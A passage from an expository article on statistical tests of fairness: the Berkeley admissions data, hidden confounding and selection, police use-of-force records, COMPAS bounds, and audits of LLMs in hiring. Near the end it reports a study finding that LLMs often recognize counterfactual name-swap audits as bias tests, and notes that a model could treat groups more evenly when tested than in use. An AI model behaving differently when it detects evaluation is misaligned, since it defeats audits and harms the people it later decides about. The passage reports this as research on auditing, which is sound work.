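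These guarantees all concern large samples, but Song and colleagues offer one for samples of any size. They calculate how far the recorded frequencies could plausibly be from the true probabilities, then find the range of causal effects compatible with any distribution within that distance. They also check whether the instrumental variable model fits any of those distributions.

Bhadane and colleagues applied a three-outcome test to Berkeley too, but to a narrower question than fairness. They asked whether the inequalities would hold if applicants' sex were set by intervention. In their model, the records are enough to answer this as long as they include both men and women, so "unidentifiable" is correct only if one sex is missing. Their method first checks that at least one man and one woman applied, then runs the frequentist test. For Berkeley, the test finds that the inequalities are satisfied,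 but this does not show that admissions were fair.

If the question is fairness itself, "do not reject" can never be the correct outcome, because for every fair university with at least two departments, there is an unfair one that would produce the same distribution of observed data. That leaves "reject" and "unidentifiable". A small sample from a university that violates an inequality may then also lead to "unidentifiable", even though more data would reveal the violation.

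A sum significantly above 1 is evidence of unfairness. If all the sums are significantly below 1, an auditor cannot determine from this kind of data whether the system is fair, however many records there are. If a sum is too close to 1 to tell, more records might help. Berkeley's p-value of zero shows that its sums are below 1 by far more than sampling error could explain, so data on more applicants would not have settled the question.

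## When a failed test does not prove unfairness

A sum significantly above 1 contradicts the model of a fair university as a whole, and that model assumes more than that sex has no direct effect on admission. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a violation need not mean sex has a direct effect, since a hidden common cause of sex and admission could also push the sum above 1.

The inequalities are derived by assuming that a committee ignoring sex would admit the same share of men as of women if everyone had to apply to its department. This is true only if the men and women in the records are equally likely to have whatever the committee is looking for. Otherwise, a fair department can fail the test.

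### Hidden common causes of the protected attribute

Suppose an employer hires purely on fluency in the local language, and birthplace influences both religion and fluency. In each of two religious groups, 90% apply for the job. Of these applicants, 80% are fluent in the first group but only 30% in the second. The employer therefore hires 72% of the whole first group and rejects 63% of the whole second group. These shares add up to 1.35, a clear violation, yet the employer never considers religion.

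A common cause of the protected attribute and the mediator does not by itself make a fair system fail the test. If birthplace influenced religion and the choice of job but had no connection with fluency, the two groups would be equally fluent and a fair employer would pass the test. But if the model allows any hidden common cause of the protected attribute and the decision, no records can count against fairness. A single unrecorded trait could then determine a person's religion, choice of job and fluency, and so explain any pattern in the data.

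Sex at birth plausibly has no such common cause. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, loosely compare the sex of everyone born in a country to a large randomized trial, though they consider even this an approximation. They reject the same assumption for race. In the United States, the race a child is born to is correlated with the family's education, income and neighborhood, and adding the parents' race to the model only moves the problem back a generation. Religion raises the same problem, because people tend to get it from their parents along with much else. In records from a single year, age cannot be separated from year of birth, so a gap between age groups may come from differences in schooling between generations.

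The standard fairness model is a template for such cases. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators and the recorded confounders, which the attribute does not influence. A double-headed arrow in the graph between the attribute and the confounders means that they may share hidden causes. Under this model, adjusting for the confounders removes every non-causal association between the attribute and the outcome, as *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) explains. In the hiring example, birthplace would be a confounder. If the records include it, an auditor can test the inequalities separately for each birthplace.

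This works only if the recorded confounders are complete and the analyst has classified them correctly. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but race can influence where people live, in which case zip code is a mediator. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) discusses prison-sentencing data that include the offense and criminal history but not family background, housing or birthplace. It extends the model to allow hidden common causes of the protected attribute and each of the other groups of variables.

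Even this extension omits the kind of confounder that makes the Berkeley case difficult, one that influences the mediator and the decision but not the protected attribute. In a case involving race, an auditor may well need to allow for both kinds of confounding.

### Selection into the records

Sex need not be close to random among people who apply to a university, even though it may be among newborns. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women are well prepared, and every department admits exactly the well-prepared applicants. All the men apply, but only the well-prepared women do, because women have heard that the university is not for them. Whatever their preparation, 90% of the applicants of each sex choose the same department.

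That department admits 450 of the 500 women in the records (90%) and rejects 450 of the 1,000 men (45%). The sum is again 1.35, so anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the department favors women by at least 35 percentage points. If the records also covered the 500 women who stayed away, the 450 women admitted would be only 45% of all women, and the sum would fall to 0.90.

Fawkes and colleagues raise this problem with data on US law students often used in fairness research. A model that ignores selection implies that every man who applied would still have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied if he had been born female. That is doubtful now and would have been absurd in the 1950s. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still manage to apply are probably exceptional, so a fair school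 should admit them at a higher rate than other applicants.

Selection is harmless if it is proportional. For example, if women overall are half as likely as men to enter the data, each woman's chance must also be half of what it would be if she were a man. Fawkes and colleagues show that the popular Adult data set cannot meet this condition. It comes from a census and includes everyone who works a positive number of hours and meets a few similar criteria. Women entered it at about 48% of men's rate. But a woman who meets the criteria is certain to be included, so the condition would require her chance as a man to be about 210%, which is impossible.

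Analysts can create the same problem by discarding records. In the earlier example of a university where all the well-prepared women apply to department 1, the fair version of that department admits 80% of its female applicants and 60% of its male applicants. Half of each sex applies there, so its larger sum is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and it passes. If an analyst keeps only the records from department 1, the sum becomes 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20, and the department fails.

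Bhadane and colleagues mention two possible signs of selection in their Berkeley data: the restriction to six departments and the smaller number of women. They argue that allowing for selection would not change their verdict of "undecidable", because it only enlarges the class of models. They are right, since the larger class still contains the fair and unfair models that already fit the records.

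The argument does not show that a verdict of "unfair" still holds, because one of the added models may be fair and explain the violation. It also applies only to an auditor who considers selection possible but knows nothing about how it worked. Knowing who had stayed away and why could rule out some of the original models, perhaps including all the fair ones.

### The dispute over police records

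*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) studies whether a civilian's race affects an officer's decision to use force. An encounter begins when an officer sees someone, and the mediator is whether the officer stops that person. Police records cover only stops, so they contain only one value of the mediator, and the inequalities therefore require equal rates of force for each race.

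Here is an example based on the researchers' contrast between assault and jaywalking. Officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians. In each group, 100 are committing assault and 100 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone who commits assault but only the Black jaywalkers. After a stop, they ignore race and use force in half of the assault cases and a tenth of the jaywalking cases.

| | White civilians | Black civilians |
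|---|---|---|
| Stops for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 50 | 60 |
| Share of stops with force | 50% | 30% |

The sum is 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20, even though race has no direct effect on force after a stop. The discrimination is all in the stops, so it would be wrong to read the sum as proof that officers are harsher on white civilians they have stopped. The discrimination still leads to more violence against Black civilians, since ten of them experience force after stops that officers would not have made had they been white.

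Knox and colleagues include such cases in their estimates of racial bias. They use an estimate from earlier research that roughly a third of stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the civilian had been white. They also assume that officers never stop someone only because the person is white, and that force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop a person of any race as in those where they would stop only minorities.

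A naive analysis of New York City records from 2003 to 2013 attributes 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination. The corrected estimate is 39%. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set the share of discriminatory stops to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians, but that fixing it changed the results only slightly.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, offer a different correction, which compares the risk of force per encounter:

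Risk ratio per encounter = (ratio of force rates among stops) × (odds that a stop involves a Black civilian) / (odds that an encounter does)

In the example, the ratio of Black to white civilians' risk of force among stops is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. There are twice as many stops of Black civilians as of white civilians, but equal numbers of encounters, so the correction doubles the ratio to 1.2. This matches the 60 uses of force against Black civilians and 50 against white civilians. For New York, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29, and the corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on the outside data used for the racial mix of encounters.

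The range is wide because nobody records whom officers see, which is a serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues used a population survey and a national survey of police contacts, which they call crude approximations. Knox and colleagues are skeptical of using population figures this way because police often stop people who live elsewhere. It is also unclear which encounters should count. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) singles out "potentially stoppable civilians", since officers would let most people they see pass whatever their race. In any case, the corrected ratio combines discrimination in stops with discrimination in force, so a high value does not show a direct effect of race on what officers do after a stop.

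Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about measuring bias in a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads reports on people the police have arrested and decides whom to charge. The arrests may be discriminatory, but they happen before the prosecutor learns anyone's race. Measuring bias in the charging decision therefore depends on whether the analyst has the information that the prosecutor used. Their condition, subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to the decisions each person would receive if perceived as Black or as white.

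Knox and colleagues, in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), reply that for police violence this condition would require different biases to cancel exactly. If the records in the example did not include the offense, the condition would hold only if officers were as violent toward jaywalkers as toward people committing assault. Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds automatically if officers do not discriminate in stops, or if no unrecorded factor influences both the stop and the use of force, but they find neither plausible.

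The two sides seem to disagree mostly about how complete the records are. If the records in the example included the offense, comparing only assaults would correctly show a 50% rate of force for both races. The argument of Gaebler and colleagues suits a prosecutor who works from a written file. But an officer on the street acts on suspicions that nobody writes down, and Gaebler and colleagues concede that use of force is difficult to study because the same officer makes both decisions.

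*Post-treatment problems* (2025) shows that if officers never stop anyone only for being white, stop records can still provide the rate of force against white civilians in encounters where officers would stop a person of any race. Under that assumption, officers would also have stopped every white civilian in the records had they belonged to a minority. The rate for minority civilians in the same kind of encounter remains unknown, because the records mix them with people whom officers stopped because of their race.

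Selection can also exaggerate bias against minorities. An undated note on the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's website, *bias both ways*, considers a case in which force after a stop depends only on a hidden factor, such as the type of officer. Suppose half the officers always use force and half never do. The peaceful officers stop 10% of the people they see, whatever their race. The violent officers stop 10% of white civilians and 20% of Black civilians. Force then occurs in half the stops of white civilians and two thirds of the stops of Black civilians, although no officer considers race after making a stop. Knox and colleagues conclude that stop records understate bias, but that conclusion depends on an assumption about force that rules out this case.

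### Merged departments and missing routes

A fair system can also fail the test when the records merge departments. Suppose chemistry admits 80% of its applicants and biology 20%, regardless of sex. 90% of men apply to chemistry and 10% to biology, while women do the reverse. With separate records for each department, the largest sum is 0.74. If the university records only that everyone applied to "science", the system fails because 74% of men are admitted and 74% of women are rejected, for a sum of 1.48.

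The same happens with the Berkeley data. They pass easily with six departments but fail when treated as a single department, because the shares of men admitted (44.5%) and women rejected (69.6%) add up to more than 1 (1.14). The earlier study of men who grew up near a college may have a similar problem, since it recorded only whether they had any education after high school. Living near a college might also affect how many years they stayed, which would raise their wages only through education but could still violate the inequalities.

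The records may also omit a second mediator. Suppose 90% of each sex apply to an engineering department, which admits every applicant who took advanced mathematics at school and nobody else. If schools steered girls away from the subject, so that 80% of the male applicants but only 30% of the female applicants took it, the sum is 1.35.

Sex really does affect admission here, unlike in the examples of confounding and selection. With only department in the records, "direct" means any effect that does not go through department, so the test correctly detects a direct effect. But that effect does not prove that the committee treated women differently from men with the same schooling. Whether the result is unfair depends on whether the mathematics requirement is acceptable, and people can disagree about that, as they do about the effect through department choice.

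If the university has recorded school mathematics, an auditor can use each combination of department and mathematics as a value of the mediator. The violation then disappears, because engineering applicants with advanced mathematics make up 72% of men and 27% of women, and the department admits all of them. But these shares add up to less than 100%, as do the shares for engineering applicants without advanced mathematics, so this test could not have detected any discrimination in engineering. A more detailed mediator makes an auditor less likely to judge a fair system unfair, but it also makes an unfair system harder to detect.

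### Sex and race as causes

All of this assumes that it makes sense to change someone's sex or race while keeping other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say this makes no sense for sex and department choice. Others object that nobody can manipulate a person's race, or that race has many separate parts, a "bundle of sticks" in the phrase Knox and colleagues quote. If sex is a similar bundle and includes schooling in mathematics, there may be no fact about whether the engineering department responds to sex or to something else.

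One reply is to keep the person the same and change what the decision-maker perceives. Gaebler and colleagues imagine replacing "white" with "Black" in an arrest report before the prosecutor reads it. This is clearly possible, and it is close to the legal idea of treating someone differently because of race. Knox and colleagues instead imagine replacing the civilian with a comparable person of another race in the same situation. That change includes skin tone, dialect and clothing, so an officer who reacts to clothing may count as reacting to race. Researchers still have to specify which of these traits they mean by race.

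Defining the cause as the sex a committee perceives, instead of sex at birth, makes it easier to define but harder to study with records. Sex at birth has few plausible common causes with admission, but it can influence admission by many routes, and school mathematics was a missing route when S meant sex at birth. Perceived sex cannot influence what the applicant did years earlier, though it is closely correlated with everything the applicant's actual sex has already influenced. School mathematics is therefore a hidden confounder when S means perceived sex, and the fair engineering department still fails the test. Experiments avoid this problem by varying the perceived trait at random, whereas an auditor with only records needs data on everything the committee considered that differs between men and women.

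## Bounds and sensitivity analyses of how unfair a system could be

When records cannot establish whether a system is fair, an auditor can still bound how unfair it might be. This is called partial identification, which means deriving the range of values a causal quantity can take given the data and the assumptions. For example, the Cai bounds on the controlled direct effect allow hidden confounding of any strength, so they are often very wide, as they were for Berkeley. A sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding and computes how the range widens as that limit rises. The ranges are narrower, but the auditor has to justify the limit.

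### The COMPAS study

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants more often than that of white defendants, and published the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses these data to estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race, age and sex on the scores. A spurious effect is a difference in scores between groups that comes from causes affecting both group membership and the score, such as neighborhood.

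They reduced every variable to two values, so a score is either high (above 5) or not, and a defendant has either more than two prior offenses or not. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a standard method that checks which variables are statistically independent of each other and finds the causal graphs that match the pattern. It allows for hidden common causes.
2. Discard graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record influences race.
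3. For each remaining graph, draw thousands of complete models that fit the records, and compute the effect of interest in each.
4. Sort the results and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

A hidden trait could take infinitely many forms, so the third step must reduce them to a manageable number. Rho and colleagues prove that a hidden trait with a limited number of categories can reproduce both the records and the effect. If race, charge, criminal record and score each have two values, 17 categories (2⁴ + 1) are enough.

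In a test on 50,000 simulated cases, the algorithm's intervals contained the true values of all three effects. The test was easy because the simulated data had no hidden confounding, although the algorithm's graph allowed for it.

In the real data, African-American defendants received a high score 25.4 percentage points more often than other defendants. The graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero, and the interval for the spurious effect is +23.5 to +27.7 points.

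The intervals for age are much wider. The direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 lies between −23.5 and +0.1 points. Another version of the effect, the change in the scores of defendants over 30 if the tool treated them as younger, lies between +3.3 and +45.1 points. Both intervals suggest that the tool gives older defendants lower scores. But a version averaged over all defendants lies between −0.4 and +9.8 points, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, and the study does not explain the discrepancy.

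The graph again sets the direct effect of sex to zero. Among men, the indirect effect of being male through charges and criminal record is between −2.0 and +16.6 points, and the spurious effect is between −12.8 and +15.2 points.

### The missing arrow from race

The zero direct effect of race follows from the graph, which the researchers chose before computing any intervals, so it is not a finding about how large the effect could be.

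If a hidden trait such as neighborhood influences both race and the score, we could build an unfair twin, as we did for Berkeley, by changing only the score each defendant would have received as a member of another group. FCI excludes such models by assuming faithfulness. It also uses statistical tests to decide which variables are independent, and these tests can miss weak associations, especially when the variables are binary. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery method could produce a somewhat different graph. Their algorithm can combine results from several graphs, but for COMPAS they used only one for each attribute.

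Because the graph rules out any effect of race, the spurious effect is the raw gap between the groups. The records show this gap directly, so the narrow interval around 25.4 points reflects sampling error, not uncertainty about hidden traits. Rho and colleagues describe the interval as the increase that a non-African-American defendant would have faced if they had been African-American. But in their graph, changing a defendant's race would not change the score.

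They argue that the spurious effect is still unfair because an algorithm might infer defendants' neighborhoods and use them against African-American defendants. That may be true, but it differs from direct discrimination, which the graph excludes by assumption.

### Intervals that depend on the prior

Rho and colleagues explain that 95% of the models that can generate the data give a value inside the interval. There are infinitely many such models, so this percentage is meaningful only if each model is first given a weight. A Bayesian prior assigns these weights. More data usually reduce the prior's influence, but not for something that is unrecorded.

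In the earlier example of the history department, the admission rate if every woman had to apply could be anything from 10% to 80%, depending on how history would treat the 70% who applied elsewhere. Here are two priors for that group, both of which sound neutral:

- Every admission rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The 95% interval for the overall rate is then 12% to 78%.
- The women belong to 16 hidden types, of which history would admit eight, and every division of the women among the types is equally likely. The interval is then 29% to 61%.

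The second interval is less than half as wide because very high or very low rates would require almost all the women to belong to types that history affects in the same way. The records contain no evidence for this, and adding a million more applicants would not make the two intervals converge.

Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest values sampled. That helps only if the sampler draws extreme models, which are very rare under the second prior. Formulas such as the Cai bounds avoid this problem because they need no prior.

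### How many people a direct effect reaches

Economists have also studied the null hypothesis of graphical fairness, which Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, call the sharp null of full mediation. Under this null, a treatment affects an outcome only through a particular mediator, for every individual. In the Berkeley case, the treatment is sex, the mediator is department and the outcome is admission.

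One of Kwon and Roth's applications is an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accept women working outside the home. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group of men the true figure, then offered all the men a choice between a gift card and a job-search service for their wives. More of the informed men chose the service, and months later more of their wives had applied for jobs. Kwon and Roth asked whether the service explained the whole effect of the information on job applications.

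Their main analysis assumes monotonicity, which here means that the information never discouraged anyone from using the service. The informed group should then contain fewer couples who did not use it. If the information affected job applications only through the service, the informed group should also contain fewer wives who applied for jobs without using the service, but the experiment found more. Kwon and Roth estimate that the information changed whether the wife applied for jobs in at least 11% of the couples who would not have used the service either way.

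The same reasoning gives a minimum for the share of people a department treats differently because of their sex. Some people would apply to the department whether they were men or women. Among them, the share of the whole population whose decision depends on sex is at least

P(d, admitted | men) − P(d, admitted | women) − (share of people who would apply to d only as men)

The last term is there because people who would apply only if they were men can raise the number of men admitted without any discrimination. The same formula holds with the sexes swapped, and with rejections in place of admissions.

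In the earlier university with only English and engineering, 20% of all men and 12% of all women apply to English and get in. Under monotonicity, nobody would choose English only as a man, so the last term is zero. At least 8% of the population would therefore get in as men but not as women. That is a fifth of the 40% who would always apply to English.

Without monotonicity, the Cai bounds for English run from −68 to +32 points, so even the direction of the effect cannot be determined from the records. Kwon and Roth also allow assumptions between full monotonicity and none, such as a limit on the share of people who break it. If 4% of people would choose English only as men, the minimum falls from a fifth to a ninth of those who would always apply. At 8% it reaches zero. An auditor can therefore report that the evidence of discrimination holds as long as fewer than 8% of people would choose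 this way, which is easier to debate than whether nobody would.

Even under full monotonicity, the Berkeley records do not reveal discrimination. Departments A and B drew a larger share of men, and the other four drew a larger share of women. Suppose that being a woman never led anyone to choose A or B over one of the other four, and never changed anyone's choice within either group of departments. Without discrimination, the share of all women admitted by each of A and B, and the share rejected, would then be no higher than the same shares of men. For each of the other four, these shares would be no lower for women than for men. The records meet all 12 of these conditions.

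Merging departments can make a fair university fail the test, but the method can be adapted to account for this. Kwon and Roth suggest assuming a maximum share of people for whom differences within a merged category matter, and rejecting the null hypothesis only if the estimated minimum is higher than that share. In the earlier science example, the merged records make it appear that sex changes the decision for at least 48% of people, although the committees ignored sex. An auditor who allowed for only 20% would wrongly find discrimination.

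### Putting a cap on the confounder

Sensitivity analysis goes back at least to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, when the statistician Jerome Cornfield considered whether a hidden factor could explain the link. The analyst assumes a strength for the hidden factor, computes the effect, and repeats this for other strengths until the conclusion changes.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) applied sensitivity analysis to fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They study predictors intended to be fair, such as one that predicts law students' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores, both of which are influenced by race. To meet Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, the predictor uses only the part of each input that the input's recorded causes, including race, do not explain.

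The model treats college grades and test scores each as a function of their recorded causes plus an error term, and the predictor is fair if the two error terms are independent. A hidden trait that influences both grades and scores would make the error terms correlated. The sensitivity parameter, p_max, is the largest correlation allowed, so 0 means no hidden confounding. For each value of p_max, Kilbertus and colleagues refit the model, compute what every student's grades and scores would have been had the student been of another race, and run the predictor on the result. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between these predictions and the ones based on the students' actual grades and scores.

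In the law school data, unfairness jumps as soon as the correlation moves away from zero, rises slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rises faster. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model causes the jump and numerical instability causes the final rise, so only the middle of the curve is informative. Data from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service gave a similar curve for a predictor that estimated health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization.

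In both data sets, the fair predictor appeared less unfair at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. But the researchers measured unfairness differently for the ordinary predictors, using the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's rather than how much their predictions would change with the person's race.

Schröder and colleagues drop the assumption about error terms and cap the confounding with a parameter called Γ (gamma). In its simplest form, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, Γ limits how much a hidden trait can change the odds of belonging to a group. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, learning the hidden trait could at most double or halve the odds that a defendant is white, compared with the odds based on the recorded information.

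They derive the range of direct, indirect and spurious effects for any Γ, then train a neural network to make accurate predictions while keeping even the worst case in each range close to zero. On simulated data with moderate confounding, the direct effect of the protected attribute on an ordinary network's predictions was between 0.06 and 0.14. It was 0.05 to 0.06 for a network trained to be fair assuming no confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the new method.

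The new method can greatly reduce accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy in that simulation fell from 0.82 with the ordinary network to 0.76 with the new method. With stronger confounding it fell from 0.80 to 0.52, so the predictions were fair but barely better than guessing. The ranges contained the true effects as long as Γ was large enough, which one can check only in a simulation.

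Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences of up to a year for drug offenses, using a survey of US prisoners. They treated race as the protected attribute and prison history as the mediator, and left out family crime history and citizenship as examples of hidden confounders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders. With Γ = 2, the new method predicted sentences of similar length for both groups. Nobody knows the true effect of race in these data, so the result illustrates the method but cannot confirm that the new predictions are fair.

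### A case that a cap can decide

Neither study covers the Berkeley problem, in which a hidden trait influences both the mediator and the decision. But we can use Γ to bound how strongly a hidden trait influences the choice of department.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women apply to department 1, which admits 80% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants. The larger of the two sums in the instrumental inequalities is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, so the university passes the test and its fairness is undecidable. The Cai bounds on the direct effect in department 1 run from −70 to +30 points.

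Now assume that, within each sex, learning an applicant's hidden traits changes the odds that he or she applies to department 1 by a factor of at most Γ. No hidden trait can then be more than Γ times as common among those who applied as among those who did not, or the reverse. Let q be the department's admission rate among the men who applied, and r the rate it would have had among the men who applied elsewhere. The cap implies that

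q/Γ ≤ r ≤ Γq

and, for rejections,

(1 − q)/Γ ≤ 1 − r ≤ Γ(1 − q)

With Γ = 2 and q = 0.80, the limits on rejections are the tighter ones. The department would reject between 10% and 40% of the men who applied elsewhere, so it would admit between 60% and 90% of them. If every man had to apply, it would therefore admit between 70% and 85%. The same calculation for women gives 30% to 55%. The ranges do not overlap, so the direct effect is between −55 and −15 points, and the university is unfair. Here are the results for other caps:

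| Cap on the confounder | Admission rate if all men applied | Admission rate if all women applied | Direct effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (no confounding) | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| Γ = 1.5 | 75% to 83% | 33% to 50% | −50 to −25 |
| Γ = 2 | 70% to 85% | 30% to 55% | −55 to −15 |
| Γ = 3 | 60% to 87% | 27% to 60% | −60 to 0 |
| No cap | 40% to 90% | 20% to 70% | −70 to +30 |

The verdict changes at Γ = 3. A fair department would then admit 60% of people, whether men or women. Of the people it would reject, 25% would apply there if they were men, but 75% would if they were women. People who know the university can judge whether this fair explanation is plausible. They might find it hard to believe that poorly qualified men would mostly avoid a department that most poorly qualified women would apply to.

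A cap is less useful for showing that a system is fair. If department 1 admitted 60% of its applicants of each sex, a cap of Γ = 1.1 would place the direct effect within four percentage points of zero, which may be close enough for practical purposes. But the range narrows to exactly zero only when Γ = 1.

Even then, the result concerns admission rates, not individuals. If a department would admit 60% of people as men and 50% as women, the share who would get in only as men could be anything from 10% to 50%. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives ranges of this kind for the share of people whom a treatment harms directly or through a mediator. These shares are not identifiable even though the paper assumes no hidden confounding. In one of its simulations, the average direct effect is positive although the treatment directly harms 41% of people.

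Yan and colleagues also analyzed Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off neighborhoods. The offer improved adults' mental health on average, but the researchers estimate that it worsened the mental health of at least 27% of participants through routes other than neighborhood poverty. This figure counts even slight declines and assumes that no unrecorded trait influences both where families live and their mental health. If the estimate is right, an average effect can hide a large group whom the direct route harms, as in the example of the coin-tossing departments.

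### Where a cap could come from

The records cannot determine the cap on hidden confounding. The admissions in the example could come from an unfair university with no hidden confounding or from a fair one with Γ = 3, and data on more applicants would not distinguish the two. Given these records, however, anyone who claims the university is fair must accept that Γ is at least 3.

Schröder and colleagues suggest two approaches. One is to compare the hidden trait with a recorded one, for example by assuming that it matters no more than the recorded trait, or no more than twice as much. The other is to report the smallest Γ at which the range includes zero and let readers decide whether confounding that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise let experts in the field judge whether p_max is plausible.

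For the gap in women's favor in Berkeley's department A, the smallest such Γ is about 1.6, ignoring sampling error. With any lower cap, the department favored women. Sex, the only recorded trait available for comparison, is much more strongly associated with department choice than that. Among applicants to the six largest departments, the odds that a woman applied to A were about a quarter of the average odds, a factor of four. If preparation mattered even half as much as sex did, it could explain the whole gap. A cap below 1.6 is therefore hard to defend, so the case remains undecided.

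In other cases, comparison with recorded traits could make a cap look safer than it is. Recorded traits are the ones that were easy to collect, and a committee may learn more from a recommendation letter than from everything in the database. Several hidden traits together could also matter more than any recorded trait, even if each matters less on its own.

If the cap on Γ is too low, the bounds can exclude the true effect. In the earlier example of the university with a hidden 20-point penalty, all the well-prepared women apply to department 1, which admits 60% of its applicants of each sex. Assuming Γ = 1.5 would place the direct effect between −17 and +17 points, but the true value is −20. The auditor could not detect this error from the records, because they don't include preparation.

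In a dispute, a plaintiff will want a low cap and the university a high one, and the same records can support either side depending on which is used. Publishing the value of Γ at which the verdict changes, before anyone argues about the cap, makes it harder to choose a cap to fit the verdict. It also gives both sides a more specific question to investigate. For example, they could measure preparation in a sample of applicants and see how strongly it predicts where men and women apply.

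## What experiments and additional data can establish

The controlled direct effect is the result of an imagined experiment that sets every applicant's sex and department. Anyone who can run that experiment doesn't need to know applicants' unrecorded reasons for choosing their departments.

### Changing one input to an algorithm

The experiment is easiest when the decision system is a computer program. An auditor runs the same application twice, changing only the recorded sex, and compares the outputs. Hidden traits can influence a program only through its inputs, which the auditor controls. The auditor uses no past decisions, so it doesn't matter how past applicants chose departments or who is missing from the records.

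If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor also sees both decisions for one application, A(0, d) and A(1, d), whereas past records contain only one of them. Suppose the coin-tossing departments used software that computed each "toss" from the applicant's file number. Their admission rates would still look fair, but changing the sex on a single file and rerunning it would reverse the decision.

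Auditors of large language models usually change the name on an application, since a résumé rarely states the applicant's race. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers prompted the models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether they would offer a phone interview.

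GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes to white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favored women.

These averages understate how often the name affected the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). The white name got a yes in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443, so most of the differences cancelled out. Even the later model with the fewest differing answers had 547 such pairs (2.3%). A model can therefore have no average gap and still fail the counterfactual notion of no direct effect. But some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since two white names might also get different answers.

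Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was about half a point or less, which is smaller than most of the significant gaps that Gao and colleagues found. The two audits used mostly different models, as well as different profiles and prompts, so each audit's results could be correct for what it tested.

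Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time when the candidates differed only in their names, but 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality. A model that treats names more evenly when it detects a test could pass an audit and still discriminate in use.

A system that passes a fairness test on one decision may still fail on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given identical résumés were up to three times more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men.

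### Proxies and people around the algorithm

A program that never receives an applicant's sex passes a test that changes only the recorded sex, but it may still use other information that reveals the applicant's sex or race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work showing that résumés stripped of identifying details can still reveal demographic identity.

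Whether this counts as a direct effect depends on the choice of mediators, as it did with the mathematics requirement for engineering. An auditor who holds dialect fixed measures only the effect of race that does not go through dialect. Changing the dialect along with the name would also capture the effect that goes through dialect, but the auditor would then have to decide what else should change, such as the applicant's school or neighborhood.

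The people who write job postings can also influence how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this with six models. Postings that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, while wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Two employers using the same model could therefore get different gender gaps in scores because their staff word postings differently.

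A recruiter may ignore the program's high scores for women but follow those for men. An auditor cannot detect this by changing the program's inputs. To test the whole process, the auditor has to send applications to the employer and see who gets a reply.

### Sending fictitious applications to employers

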